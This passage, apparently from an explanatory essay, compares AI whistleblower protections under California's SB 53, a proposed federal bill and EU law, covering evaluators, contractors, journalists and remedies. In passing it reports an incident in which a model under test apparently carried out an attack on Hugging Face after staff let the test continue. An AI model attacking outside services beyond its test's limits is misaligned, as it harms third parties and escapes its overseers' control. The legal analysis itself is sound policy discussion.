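The federal bill might not protect her for sending the same letter. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend adding state attorneys general to the bill's list of recipients, which implies they are not on it now. SB 53 would still protect her, but an evaluator in a state without such a law would need to write to a federal agency instead.

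An infrastructure engineer finds the same result while repairing a storage system and sends it to the attorney general. SB 53 doesn't protect him, because assessing such risks isn't his job, and California's general law doesn't protect him, because the company has broken no law. If the company then publishes a safety report claiming that the model gives no such help, he gains protection, because a false statement about catastrophic risk violates SB 53 and any California employee may report a violation. His protection therefore depends on what the company has published, which he may never have read.

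He could take the result to the evaluator and let her report it, but SB 53 wouldn't stop the company from firing him for telling her. The federal bill would protect him for going to a federal agency if he reasonably believed the company had not responded appropriately.

It is less certain that SB 53 protects a contractor who helped with the test. The law refers to employees, but Greenberg Traurig warns AI companies that California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two businesses as joint employers of the same person. A staffing agency worker who works at the company every day under its managers could reasonably argue that the law covers her. A self-employed consultant with her own clients would have a weaker argument, though the federal bill would cover her.

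Legal protection for an AI company's employees and contractors might not cover a METR evaluator who found a danger. Gitau and colleagues point out that outside evaluators often work for an organisation that has only a partnership with the AI company, so they are neither its employees nor its independent contractors. They propose covering anyone to whom a company has given access to a private AI system under a written agreement. The US Supreme Court similarly extended protection in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), holding that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a listed company's contractors as well as the company's own. Even if an AI company can't fire evaluators, it can withdraw their access, so a law would have to treat that as a possible form of retaliation.

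The last employee gives the test result to a journalist. SB 53, California's general law and the federal bill don't list journalists as recipients, and the federal immunity for trade secrets doesn't apply either. Even the safety evaluator would lose her protection if she went to a newspaper instead of the attorney general. EU law protects the people it covers when they disclose publicly, but only in limited circumstances. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect public disclosures when official reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

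The federal bill would give an employee who wants public attention another option, because it protects reports to any member of Congress. A senator can question the company in a public hearing without revealing the pathogen's details.

These lists of recipients also matter to the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. METR is not a government agency, so telling its evaluators about a danger is not a protected disclosure under SB 53 and would not be one under the federal bill. The researchers' objections to their managers are more likely to qualify, if they concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law.

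### How broad the protection should be

Companies have a good argument against a law that protects every disclosure. LawAI points out that under such a law, a company could hire a rival's employee and obtain the rival's model weights or training methods through a supposed safety warning. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. A public warning about a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce that ability.

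The argument for broader protection is that a narrow law leaves out serious dangers. In another of LawAI's examples, tests show that a model gives excellent advice on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Conventional bombs are not on SB 53's list of weapons, and a human would carry out the attack, so the danger would probably fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, however many people might die.

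Broader protection would probably also bring more mistaken reports. In a hypothetical example, a state office receives four reports a year under a narrow law, three of them about real dangers, and twenty under a broad law, six of them about real dangers. The broad law uncovers three more dangers but brings thirteen more false alarms. If each false alarm takes two weeks to check, that adds 26 weeks of work, or about nine weeks for each additional danger. Nine weeks of an official's time would be well worth it to discover that a model can help someone build a weapon.

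A false alarm does much more harm if it appears in a newspaper, because the company can't undo the publicity and rivals keep whatever they learned. So it makes sense to protect a wide range of reports but restrict who may receive them. LawAI suggests protecting any good-faith report of a substantial and specific danger. If companies fear for their secrets, it suggests requiring employees to send these reports to a designated government office that can handle them securely.

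Under that compromise, a report may lead to no action if the office's staff can't interpret a test result or their superiors don't want to confront the company, and the employee has no other protected way to raise the danger. The exception that Gitau and colleagues propose for failed or futile reports would help, though employees and companies would argue about when a report had failed. A fixed deadline for the office to reply would settle many of those arguments.

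The federal bill limits its breadth differently, by protecting a report of danger only if the company has failed to respond appropriately to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want to remove this condition. They argue that employees would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, and that no comparable statute contains such a condition. They also argue that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert and decided the test could continue. A lawyer could call that a response, and it became clear only after the attack whether the response was appropriate.

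Their objection is a little too strong. The employee would only need to reasonably believe that the response was inadequate, and the condition gives people a reason to let the company fix a problem first. But employees often can't see what the company has done about a danger, especially if the work is compartmentalized. It would be fairer to require the company to show that it had dealt with the danger and told the employee so.

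### Whether protection changes behaviour

A whistleblower law can leave employees unprotected if it defines too narrowly who is covered. Gitau and colleagues report that the US Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, eight years after passing it. SB 53's definition of a covered employee could cause a similar problem, because a company can argue that safety was not part of someone's job.

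Employees also have to know that a law protects them. In a March report cited by Sayidali and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, said that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The federal bill would make such agreements unenforceable against a whistleblower but, unlike the SEC's rule on securities violations, wouldn't punish a company for writing one. SB 53 forbids such contracts for covered employees and requires companies to tell them about their rights every year, though an infrastructure engineer may not get this notice.

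Employees may also care less about protection than about whether the recipient of their report can act on it, as the 1981 survey of federal employees suggested. SB 53 protects an evaluator who reports a danger that breaks no law, but the fines that Kodama and Chen describe apply only to violations. The attorney general might find the report alarming but have no obvious power to stop the release.

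The size of the remedy matters too, and at AI companies much of an employee's pay is in shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign the company's exit contract. Suppose a company fires an employee who earns $400,000 a year and cancels $2 million of his shares, and he wins his case 18 months later under the federal bill. He has lost $600,000 in wages, so double back pay comes to $1.2 million before interest. If the court decides the bill doesn't cover the shares, or that nobody can value shares in a private company, he is still $1.4 million worse off than if he had kept his job.

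Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity. They also want it to forbid threats to an employee's immigration status, since someone on a work visa may have to leave the country long before a court hears the case.

Larger penalties might prevent more retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation under this proposal, while SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.02% of that revenue.

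Another approach is to pay whistleblowers. The SEC offers rewards for reports of securities fraud, and the False Claims Act lets people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Legal 500 notes that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no direct rewards. An employee might still qualify under existing programmes if an AI company lied to investors or to a government customer. The SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers who exaggerated their use of AI.

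Rewards of this kind depend on a fraud that produces a payment, and a lawful danger usually produces none. They would also have to be very large to outweigh what a well-paid researcher could lose. If an employee sees a 20% chance of losing $2 million in equity and a 5% chance of receiving a reward, the reward has to be $8 million to cover the expected loss. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for any report that leads a company to fix a serious danger. It would need to pay more for early reports, because employees might otherwise gain by waiting until the danger was easier to prove.
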